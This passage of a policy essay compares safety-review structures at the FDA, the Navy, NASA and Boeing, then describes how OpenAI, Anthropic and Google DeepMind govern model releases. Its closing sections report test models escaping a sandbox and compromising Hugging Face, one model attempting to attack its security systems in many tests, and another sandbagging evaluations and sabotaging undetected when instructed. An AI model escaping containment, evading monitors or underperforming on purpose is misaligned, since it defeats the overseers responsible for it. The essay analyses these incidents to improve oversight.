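Kutz also described how his investigators tested the customers by setting up a fake IRB, with a mailbox for an office, and advertising "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol, asking to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. According to BioWorld, Representative Bart Stupak had wanted to know whether researchers were choosing boards for their speed and low prices. The submission suggests that at least one company would pick a board without finding out much about it, though the company may only have wanted a quick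 answer, not a lenient one.

### Choosing a board or shopping for one

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wants academics to be able to choose their review board, as drug companies already can. Under its proposal, federally funded researchers could pick any properly registered outside board, and their university would have to accept its decision. Researchers would pay for the review from their grants, so they could compare prices. IFP also suggests limiting the choice to accredited boards, protecting researchers from retaliation, and having the government make spot checks.

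IFP's strongest argument is that outside boards can be faster. One researcher waited two and a half years for permission to study samples that a biobank already held. An accredited commercial board that saw an anonymous version of the proposal said it would probably have taken about a week and charged $1,105. IFP also argues that an outside board is harder for a powerful professor to influence and learns more because it reviews hundreds of similar trials. It cites the death of Jesse Gelsinger in a 1999 gene therapy trial. The lead investigator had a financial stake in a company that could profit from the trial, and mostly internal reviewers oversaw the work.

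These are real advantages, especially where a board's members all know the applicant. But the proposal would give the applicant the power that Gujarat's plants had over their auditors. The comparison is imperfect, because a plant over the limit wanted a false reading, whereas most researchers don't want to hurt their subjects. The danger is that a few researchers would use the choice to avoid a careful board, though many would only want a faster one.

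Letting applicants choose their review board could greatly improve their chances of approval. Suppose there are ten boards, and each has a 10% chance of approving a certain dangerous study. An applicant who must accept one board's answer has a 10% chance of approval, but one who can try all ten in turn has about a 65% chance, because the chance that every board refuses is 0.9^10, or about 35%. This assumes that the boards judge independently and don't know about earlier refusals. Requiring applicants to disclose those refusals would remove much of the advantage.

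IFP replies that careless review is against a board's interests, because a failed federal audit or a bad reputation could ruin it. Coast's fate supports this, but it took an undercover investigation to expose the board. Until then, Coast had approved protocols for drugs from major pharmaceutical companies. Federal inspections are so rare that most boards have little reason to expect one. IFP itself rejects more audits of university boards because the government lacks the capacity to do them, yet its own safeguards include spot checks.

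Those checks would be easier in a concentrated market. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropic organisation that advocates policy reform, reports that two companies, Advarra and WCG, handle nearly all the US drug trials that for-profit boards review. A large company has a valuable reputation to protect, and inspectors could cover much of the market by visiting two firms. But if either became lax, it would harm thousands of studies, and its customers would have few alternatives.

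Institutions could get most of the benefit of outside boards without letting applicants choose them. Trudo Lemmens, a law professor at the University of Toronto, proposes in *HHS also faulted in GAO investigation* that a regulator decide which boards may review which kinds of research, or give particular boards authority over a region. France already assigns studies to its official committees by lot. The US could do the same with accredited boards that have the right expertise, and set a fixed fee and a deadline. This would give up the competition on price and speed that IFP wants, but the deadline would limit the worst delays.

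Ethics review would still lack a counterpart to Gujarat's repeat checks, because nobody can measure a board's judgment the way an engineer can remeasure smoke. The mock protocols that GAO suggested are probably the closest substitute. If regulators sent them to boards regularly and published the results, applicants and universities could compare boards on how many hazards they caught as well as how fast they replied.

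## Where did reviewers withstand pressure, and what protected them?

Reviewers have withstood pressure most reliably where work could not proceed without their agreement and where the people pressuring them had no power over their jobs. These conditions helped a new reviewer at the FDA keep thalidomide off the US market, and the US Navy includes them in its rules for certifying submarines. Reviewers at NASA and Boeing lacked at least one of them. In a later FDA case, over the drug eteplirsen, the reviewers had secure jobs, but their superior overruled them.

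### Thalidomide and the sixty-day clock

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. About a month later her supervisors gave her an application from the drug company Merrell to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already widely used in Europe. In an oral history published by the FDA, she recalled that they chose her because she was the newest reviewer and sleeping pills seemed easy.

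Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, even if the reviewer had forgotten the date. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* adds that Kelsey needed proof of danger to refuse the application outright, and she had none. But she could tell Merrell in writing that its application was incomplete, as long as she listed what was missing. When Merrell sent more material, the 60 days began again. She could therefore keep delaying the drug without proof of danger, as long as she could show that Merrell had not demonstrated its safety.

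Kelsey reviewed the application alongside a chemist and a pharmacologist, and any one of the three could hold it up. All three found problems in the first round. The chemist, Lee Geismar, read German and caught mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, questioned how well the body absorbed the drug, since animals might tolerate large doses only because they absorbed so little. Kelsey thought that many of the 30 or so doctors' reports read like testimonials. She had once vetted papers for the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, where she and her colleagues kept an informal list of doctors whose names often appeared on poor submissions. At the FDA she found many of the same names in drug applications.

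Kelsey depended on Merrell for most of her evidence, and the company did not volunteer the most important part. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had seen the letter but had not mentioned it in several telephone calls. Kelsey asked for more proof of safety, and then for evidence about pregnancy, because a drug that damaged an adult's nerves might also harm a fetus. Merrell had studied only the drug's use late in pregnancy. Kelsey did not foresee missing limbs, and the rule did not require her to. She could object because nobody had shown that the drug was safe.

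#### The company's campaign

Merrell wanted to start selling thalidomide before Christmas, the best season for sedatives, and its staff kept telephoning Kelsey about it. They also complained to her superiors, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). Such lobbying was normal. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* says that drug companies regarded "open-door access" to FDA officials as their prerogative, and that before Kelsey's time they had often taken reviewers to lunch at fancy restaurants. In September 1961 Merrell brought its own clinical investigators to a conference with the FDA. Kelsey found such meetings an ordeal, because a company invites people it knows will support it. The investigators' criticism stopped when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy and they realised they had no data.

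Kelsey signed the letters to Merrell herself, but that alone would not have protected her from a superior who wanted to please the company and could have given the application to somebody else or told her to let the 60 days run out. Ralph Smith, who headed her bureau and had recruited her, instead joined her at a meeting with Murray and left the application with her. Merrell had no power over Smith's career or hers. Kelsey also had another possible employer in NIH, which had offered her a job in 1960 and employed her husband.

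Kelsey did not think reviewers should have to rely on this. In a memo to FDA officials about the pressure, she warned that an alternative to quitting "might be to yield to the pressure". She later said that an experienced bureaucrat would never have written the memo.

#### Where the drug got through

On November 30, 1961, Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The Los Angeles Times reports that an estimated 10,000 babies were harmed worldwide. The FDA found about 17 in the United States, and in roughly half of those cases the mother had obtained the drug abroad.

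The others were born after Merrell gave thalidomide to American doctors for "trials". Merrell needed Kelsey's approval to sell the drug, but a company could give doctors an unapproved drug for testing without asking the FDA. Merrell had reported 30 or 40 investigators to the agency. After the withdrawal, the FDA learned that more than 1,000 doctors had received the drug. Some of them had heard that it was about to go on sale and that they didn't need to worry much about keeping records. A reviewer can therefore block an application without preventing the harm, if the product can reach patients without her approval.

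A 1962 law dealt with both weaknesses. Companies had to send the FDA safety information before testing a drug on people, and they could no longer start selling one just because a deadline had passed.

### Eteplirsen: an override on the record

The 1962 law protects reviewers against a company that hopes to outlast them but not against their own superiors, as the 2016 dispute over eteplirsen shows. The company Sarepta developed the drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that mainly affects boys, in which the muscles lack the protein dystrophin. Sarepta's main trial had 12 patients. In a later study, the drug raised dystrophin to an average of less than 0.5 per cent of the normal level.

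The FDA's reviewers did not believe this was enough to help anyone. Ellis Unger directed the office responsible for the review. He wrote that four offices had concluded that Sarepta had not shown the drug to be effective at the dose studied, and that the head of a fifth had agreed verbally, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre and outranked all of them, decided to approve it anyway. She used accelerated approval, which lets the agency accept a laboratory measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, as long as the company later runs a trial to confirm that benefit. Fortune (2016) quotes her argument that drugs for rare diseases are especially hard to develop because so few people have each disease.

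Unger appealed in July 2016 under the FDA's written procedure for scientific disputes. The acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, presented the case to the commissioner, Robert Califf, in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (2016). Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that when Califf circulated a draft decision in Woodcock's favour, Unger questioned whether she had considered all the relevant evidence, and Borio objected that the draft played down how little dystrophin the patients had produced. Califf still deferred to Woodcock. The FDA approved eteplirsen that September and published the memos, including two senior officials' view that there was "no scientific basis" for expecting a benefit, according to Endpoints News' *FDA officials*.

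This was a legitimate override by the standard set out at the start. Outsiders could also see from the published record that she was concerned Sarepta might run out of money for research, which is a more debatable consideration.

The appeal gave the reviewers a hearing, but Califf sided with Woodcock. According to the Pink Sheet, he did so partly because he did not want a political appointee like himself interfering in drug approvals. That rule is sensible and normally protects reviewers from politicians, but here it made the only person who could overrule Woodcock reluctant to do so.

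#### What happened afterwards

Later trials have not vindicated the approval. Sarepta was late in starting the confirmatory trial that the FDA had required for eteplirsen. That trial compares higher doses with the approved one and has no placebo group, so it can show whether a higher dose works better but does not directly compare the drug with no treatment. After the FDA had approved five Duchenne treatments that rely on shortened forms of dystrophin, Public Citizen wrote that none had shown a convincing clinical benefit over a placebo. In November 2025, Sarepta announced that a placebo-controlled trial of two similar drugs, golodirsen and casimersen, had missed its main goal. This trial did not test eteplirsen and could have missed a small benefit, but the reviewers' doubts look better founded now than in 2016.

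Unger was still running his office when golodirsen came up for review in 2019. Citeline's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that his staff refused the drug, Sarepta appealed, and Peter Stein, the head of the Office of New Drugs, granted the appeal while criticising the company for the overdue trial. Unger had kept his post after publicly opposing his boss, and he was still willing to say no. But his superiors had overruled his office twice on the same kind of evidence, and a company with a third such drug would have had good reason to expect them to do it again.

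### Submarines: certification by three separate groups

At the FDA, the official who could overrule the reviewers was also their boss. The US Navy divides these powers for submarines, so the manager who has to deliver a boat on time cannot relax its safety rules.

The Navy adopted this system, called SUBSAFE, after the submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The most likely cause was a leaking pipe joint. During the boat's last stay in the shipyard, workers had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. About 14% of those were substandard. If the rest were no better, the *Thresher* went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

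Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, described to Congress how three groups now share the work:

- Programme managers build and maintain the submarines, and answer for cost and schedule.
- The technical authority, made up of engineers who each hold a formal warrant for one subject, sets the requirements. Only they can approve an exception.
- The safety and quality office audits everyone, including contractors and the Navy's own headquarters.

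Before a submarine can begin sea trials, the programme manager must collect the records of its design, construction and testing. The technical authority and the safety office must both approve them. A senior official then confirms that everyone has agreed and discusses any dissent. A second review takes place after the trials, before the boat can operate without restrictions.

SUBSAFE also has an unusually direct defence against prestige. Without signed records of the work, there is no basis for certification, "no matter who did the work or how ...". SUBSAFE also covers only whether the boat will stay watertight and can get back to the surface, so reviewers don't have to weigh those questions against the success of a mission.

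#### How good is the record?

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the 40 years before Sullivan testified. It lost only one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. But submarines in 1915 were far more dangerous than nuclear ones, so better engineering and training must explain part of the improvement. The comparison cannot show how much came from separating the three groups.

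The Navy also had to maintain the structure. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency and a habit of treating standards as goals rather than requirements. In 1985 the Navy made the safety office independent within its directorate to strengthen the audits.

Signed records also depend on the honesty of the people who sign them. In 2021 a former metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to fraud after falsifying strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines over about three decades. The Navy had insisted on evidence, but the supplier produced that evidence itself, and audits missed the fraud for many years.

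### NASA: safety staff paid by the programme

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, because insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared the shuttle programme with the Navy's SUBSAFE programme and found that NASA had combined nearly all the responsibilities the Navy kept separate. The shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, costs, technical requirements and exceptions to them. It also "bought" safety services from NASA's regional centres, so the safety staff depended for their livelihoods on the programme they were supposed to check. One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held four roles and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

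During the flight, a team of engineers studying the foam strike asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have proved it. The board wrote that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof". In 1961, by contrast, Merrell had to supply the missing evidence if it wanted to sell its drug. Worried NASA engineers exchanged emails that never reached the managers in charge of the mission, and the safety staff at the main meetings were largely silent.

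NASA already knew what the Navy did differently. In a report on submarine safety dated six weeks before the accident, NASA (2002) listed a central technical authority and independent compliance checks among the Navy's strengths. The commission on the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* had called for an independent safety office in 1986. NASA set one up at headquarters, but government auditors reported in 1990 that safety staff at its centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they oversaw.

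The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks US Air Force launches. About 2.9% of the rockets it helped to verify failed, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The Air Force and commercial companies flew different rockets and payloads, so the checking probably explains only part of the gap. The board also picked its three models of good practice because they had succeeded. It did not look for organisations with the same structure and a poor record, which would have been a better test.

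#### What became of NASA's technical authority

The board recommended a technical authority with its own funding from headquarters, no responsibility for cost or schedule, and sole power to grant exceptions. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* quotes the chairman of the House committee overseeing NASA, who said the agency's first ideas fell "significantly short of the mark". NASA then came closer to the Navy's model when its chief engineer gave warrants to individual experts, who drew their funding from a central pool and did not report to programme managers.

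That version lasted only until 2006, when a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into the engineering departments of NASA's centres. The move had some logic, because engineers who work on a spacecraft every day know it best and the warrant holders had been spread thin, but it also put the holders of the authority closer to the people whose work they judged. The new arrangement kept two important protections. Holders of technical authority still get their funding from outside the programme, and a disagreement moves up level by level, to the administrator if necessary, as NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains.

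The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, in June 2024, suggests that these protections are not enough. Several thrusters failed on the way to the International Space Station, and the two astronauts, who had expected to be away for eight days, returned on another company's spacecraft in March 2025. Investigators appointed by NASA found that the agency's desire to have two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden concerns about Starliner's technical problems, according to Aerospace America. NASA accepted their findings of "leadership missteps" and "cultural breakdowns". A dispute procedure that ends with the administrator is weakest when, as in this case, the pressure comes from an aim that NASA's top leaders share.

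In February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced that the agency would rebuild its own engineering expertise and return to hands-on "oversight" of contractors' work, rather than "insight" into it, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had criticised the opposite change in 2003.

### Boeing: certifiers on the company's payroll

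The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of every airliner, so it lets some of Boeing's employees certify aircraft on its behalf. The FAA used to choose these employees, who reported to it, but Boeing now manages them in a special unit. They know the aircraft far better than most outsiders could, but Boeing pays them and can affect their careers.

Boeing surveyed its safety reviewers in 2016, and the House Transportation Committee published the results in its 2020 report on the 737 MAX, the airliner whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Of those who replied, 39% said they had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In the 2014 survey of ethics board members, 10% had felt pressure from their institution. The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the Boeing figure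 is high on its own.

The committee also described a case in which reviewers stayed silent. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software later implicated in both crashes activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. Several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test. They were free to tell the agency, but the committee found no sign that any of them did. They may have feared for their careers or believed their colleagues' assurances that pilots would react faster in practice.

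#### The 2020 law and its results

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law prohibited supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with these employees, for example by threatening them or giving them conflicting duties. It also required the FAA to approve each employee's appointment and assign its own advisers to stay in contact with them.

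After more than 250 interviews, an expert panel set up under the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide whom the company lays off first. The ban covered threats, but it is hard to show that someone got a disappointing pay rise because they refused to sign.

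The law did not stop cruder pressure either. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX, which the member had found did not comply with the standards, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The regulator did learn of the alleged pressure, which is some improvement on 2012.

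The FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for three years from June 2025. It had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX in 2019 and for each new 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. Boeing's certifiers therefore have more responsibility than they did two years ago, while the company still decides their pay.

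### Which protections held?

The table compares six structural protections across the cases. "Untested" means events never tested the protection, or there is no good evidence of what happened when they did. The NASA column describes the shuttle programme before the *Columbia* accident.

| Protection | Thalidomide | Eteplirsen | SUBSAFE | NASA | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval by default | Held, by repeated letters | Held against the company, not against a superior | Held | Failed: engineers had to prove danger | Untested |
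| Separate reporting line | Held | Absent: reviewers worked for the person who overruled them | Held, after repairs in 1985 | Failed | Failed, then partly restored |
| Control of evidence | Failed: company kept quiet | Held | Mostly held, but a supplier forged tests | Failed: no images | Failed: test result not passed on |
| Job security | Held | Held | Untested | Failed: programme paid safety staff | Weak: pay and layoffs |
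| Written overrides | Untested | Held | Held: exceptions need formal approval | Failed: programme excused itself | Untested |
| Contact with an outside authority | Untested | Untested | Untested | Failed: outside reviewers could only advise | Failed in 2012, better since |

A default of no approval protected Kelsey the most, because delay hurt the company instead of her. This default works only if reviewers can also say what evidence they need. NASA's engineers knew what evidence they needed, but the people they had to convince refused to provide it.

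Of these protections, reviewers' control of the evidence failed most often. Kelsey learned about the nerve damage from a journal, and she might have missed it. The same weakness let Duke's officials keep a damaging critique from their own reviewers. A separate reporting line does not fix this, because a reviewer with an independent boss may still be relying on the applicant's account of the facts.

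Separate reporting lines matter most when the pressure comes from inside the organisation, as it did at NASA and Boeing. Like a chief risk officer's direct line to the board, they depend on someone at the top wanting to hear bad news. Separate funding matters for the same reason it did for Gujarat's auditors. NASA's history is the clearest warning, since the agency twice created an independent office after an accident and each time left it weaker than investigators had recommended.

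Written overrides are useful because people can check the decision later. They did not stop the approval of eteplirsen, and they shouldn't be expected to stop a determined superior. But anyone can now compare Woodcock's reasons with the trial results, much as published minutes let outsiders check on a biosafety committee. An official who expects this scrutiny may also take more care, though a single case can't show whether Woodcock did.

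Like the medical scandals, these cases became famous because of how they ended. A reviewer who was as stubborn as Kelsey about a sleeping pill that turned out to be harmless would have been forgotten, even though she would have had the same protections.

### What the protections cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. Thalidomide's 18 months under review hardly mattered because it was a sleeping pill, but delay matters a great deal for Duchenne, because boys cannot regain the muscle they lose while the FDA waits for a better trial. If eteplirsen had worked, Unger's position would have harmed patients, and few people would have known, because there is no record of whom an unavailable drug would have helped. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year. Critics replied that other things had changed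 too, including how many promising drugs were left to find, but some slowing was probably unavoidable.

Separation can also cut reviewers off from the work and from one another. Kelsey's chemist, pharmacologist and medical officers belonged to different branches, and she remembered that they were "not much of a team". The FDA later put all three professions into the same divisions so they could talk more often. The Navy reduces the problem by sending many of its designers and senior managers to sea on each submarine's trials, which gives them a personal interest in its safety and close knowledge of the boat. Boeing's certifiers are the closest of all to the work they review. Replacing them with FAA staff would make the reviewers more independent, but the agency would have to hire and train many more engineers, and for some years the new reviewers would know less about the aircraft than the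 people they replaced.

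## Who can overrule the safety reviewers inside an AI lab?

At OpenAI, the chief executive can overrule the safety reviewers, and the board can reverse that decision. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also kept release decisions inside the company. In the disputes of 2026, nobody has pointed to a recommendation from reviewers that a chief executive rejected, but the labs don't normally publish those recommendations, so outsiders would have trouble finding one.

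### How a model gets approved for release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that could contribute to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: making biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A release goes through five steps:

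1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.
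5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The chief executive or the same designate also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and the chief executive decides whether to reappoint them. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so leaders may decide without it. This prevents a slow committee from holding up an urgent decision, but it also stops members from delaying a decision to get more evidence, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

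The board committee is further removed from the chief executive. Peters reports in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that in September 2024 it gained the authority to delay launches. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it around the same time. It is less clear whether directors would use their power against a popular chief executive. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI safety team, complained on leaving in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI.

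A California law also requires large AI developers, including OpenAI, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy this law and European rules, covers smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people. It requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, but refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides. The law therefore requires OpenAI to follow its own procedure, which lets the chief executive accept the risk.

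OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves a lot of room for judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the 2025 version for its clearer structure and for covering the risk that a model might misbehave while OpenAI is using it internally, but objected that the framework mostly doesn't set out how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Without such a standard, a reviewer has little basis for objecting when an executive thinks the evidence is good enough.

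#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that version, staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards, colleagues commented, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decided together whether to go ahead. Before proceeding, they had to send their decision and the reports to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose most of its directors, though a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers.

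Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the "critical capability levels" can't be generally released until an internal governance body accepts the case for its safety. Google has several such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025 rules) | Google DeepMind (2025 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Staff | Staff |
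| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues and some outside experts | Internal safety specialists |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Who can reverse the decision | Board | Board | Google's senior management |
| Who controls the reviewers' posts | Chief executive or a designate | Company management; the board can replace the chief executive | Google |

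Both labs can rewrite these rules. Anthropic issued a third version in February 2026 that relaxed its earlier promise to stop if its safeguards weren't ready. The 2025 column shows how Anthropic divided power at that time, and some details may differ from its current rules.

At both labs a founder has held a leading review post. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, and in 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council. Like the department heads who chaired some ethics boards, a founder is hard to intimidate. But founders have worked with the chief executive for years and usually own a sizable stake in the company, so they have personal and financial reasons to want a release to go ahead.

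### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Requiring approval for release can't prevent harm that a model causes during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach to an unreleased model. Thalidomide similarly reached American patients through trials that required no approval.

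Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. This account comes from *New York Times* reporters who saw the messages, in an article that The Straits Times republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

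OpenAI's own statements partly support the employees. The company acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It added in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards then used on its released products would probably have prevented the attack, but it wasn't applying them to the tests.

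The executives' decision resembles an informal override, because they had authority over the two employees and chose to carry on, and the public found out only because reporters saw the emails. But the Safety Advisory Group may never have heard about the problem. In that case the executives didn't overrule the group, and the warning never reached the people meant to act on it, as with Boeing's simulator test. If the group did know, the more important question is why it didn't stop the tests.

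### What happened to the preparedness team?

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed models for catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and that the company described the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

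Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. Constantin is concerned that no single team now sees all the risks together. That could matter for a model that is only moderately worrying in each area but dangerous when someone combines its abilities.

The reviewers' independence depends more on whom these leaders answer to than on whether they form a team. OpenAI says they all report to Jain, whose job is safety. But if they also depend on the managers of the teams they sit in, they are more like the risk staff inside HBOS's divisions, who came to share their divisions' goals.

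OpenAI's preparedness work had changed hands several times before. The company moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in early 2025 to work on healthcare. By then, according to Obsolete, OpenAI had spread preparedness work across several teams and put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance. In December 2025 the company was advertising for a new head of preparedness, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

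Others left in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* names four people who had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the former head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025. Like HBOS's risk directors, who served only briefly, OpenAI's safety leaders may not have been in the job long enough to gain much standing. But turnover by itself isn't evidence that anyone pushed them out, because people leave for many reasons. Candela, for example, said he wanted to get back to building things.

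### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major products. He resigned after three and a half years and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "culture is broken", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's account of the essay.

OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". Robinson's main argument is that this guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the models become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He also wrote that he never met an OpenAI colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors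 safe.

An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He said it was also strengthening security in its test environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can pause when it finds a problem and still rely too much on finding problems late. The shuttle programme and Boeing show that a safety-conscious industry can also have weak reviewers, so hiring people from aviation might not help as much as Robinson expects. His best evidence is his account that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had a chance to consider big changes. If the person writing the safety reports had no time to question the process, reviewers could have gone along with releases without anyone telling them to.

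Robinson concluded that stronger incentives for safety need to come from outside the company. AI executives signed a pledge with President Trump the same week, but it was not binding.

### When caution prevailed

OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down several times in 2026. If a written rule required it, they should slow down again next time, even under a leader who would rather carry on. A leader's choice is less dependable because the leader can change their mind.

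#### GPT-6 Astra

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from tests of its upcoming model Astra that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

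This case is the best evidence that a gate worked. OpenAI wrote the commitment before it had a model that the commitment covered, and it acted on a suspicion within a day. Later tests confirmed the suspicion when Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and used them to take control of the computer running the browser.

OpenAI's response was still narrower than its written rule. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified sufficient safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it in August. It continued some work on Astra under the new security rules. On September 1 it announced that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and it released GPT-6 Astra two days later. The company therefore defined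 the safety standard when it already had a finished product that needed to meet it. This resembles HBOS's habit of raising limits that a division had already reached, although OpenAI also spent heavily on new protections.

OpenAI based its decision partly on tests that gave models an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra tried in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that when Astra was instructed to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI considered this risk acceptable because Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall. Readers can disagree, but OpenAI published the evidence against its own decision, as the FDA did with eteplirsen.

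#### The training pauses

OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety, and that the framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical level.

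But the framework probably did not cause the two-week pause. *Path to Astra* says the pause came in the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack and was meant to make the training systems more secure. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, and Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outrunning safety. The pause looks more like a choice by leaders who had just seen what could go wrong than the result of a threshold.

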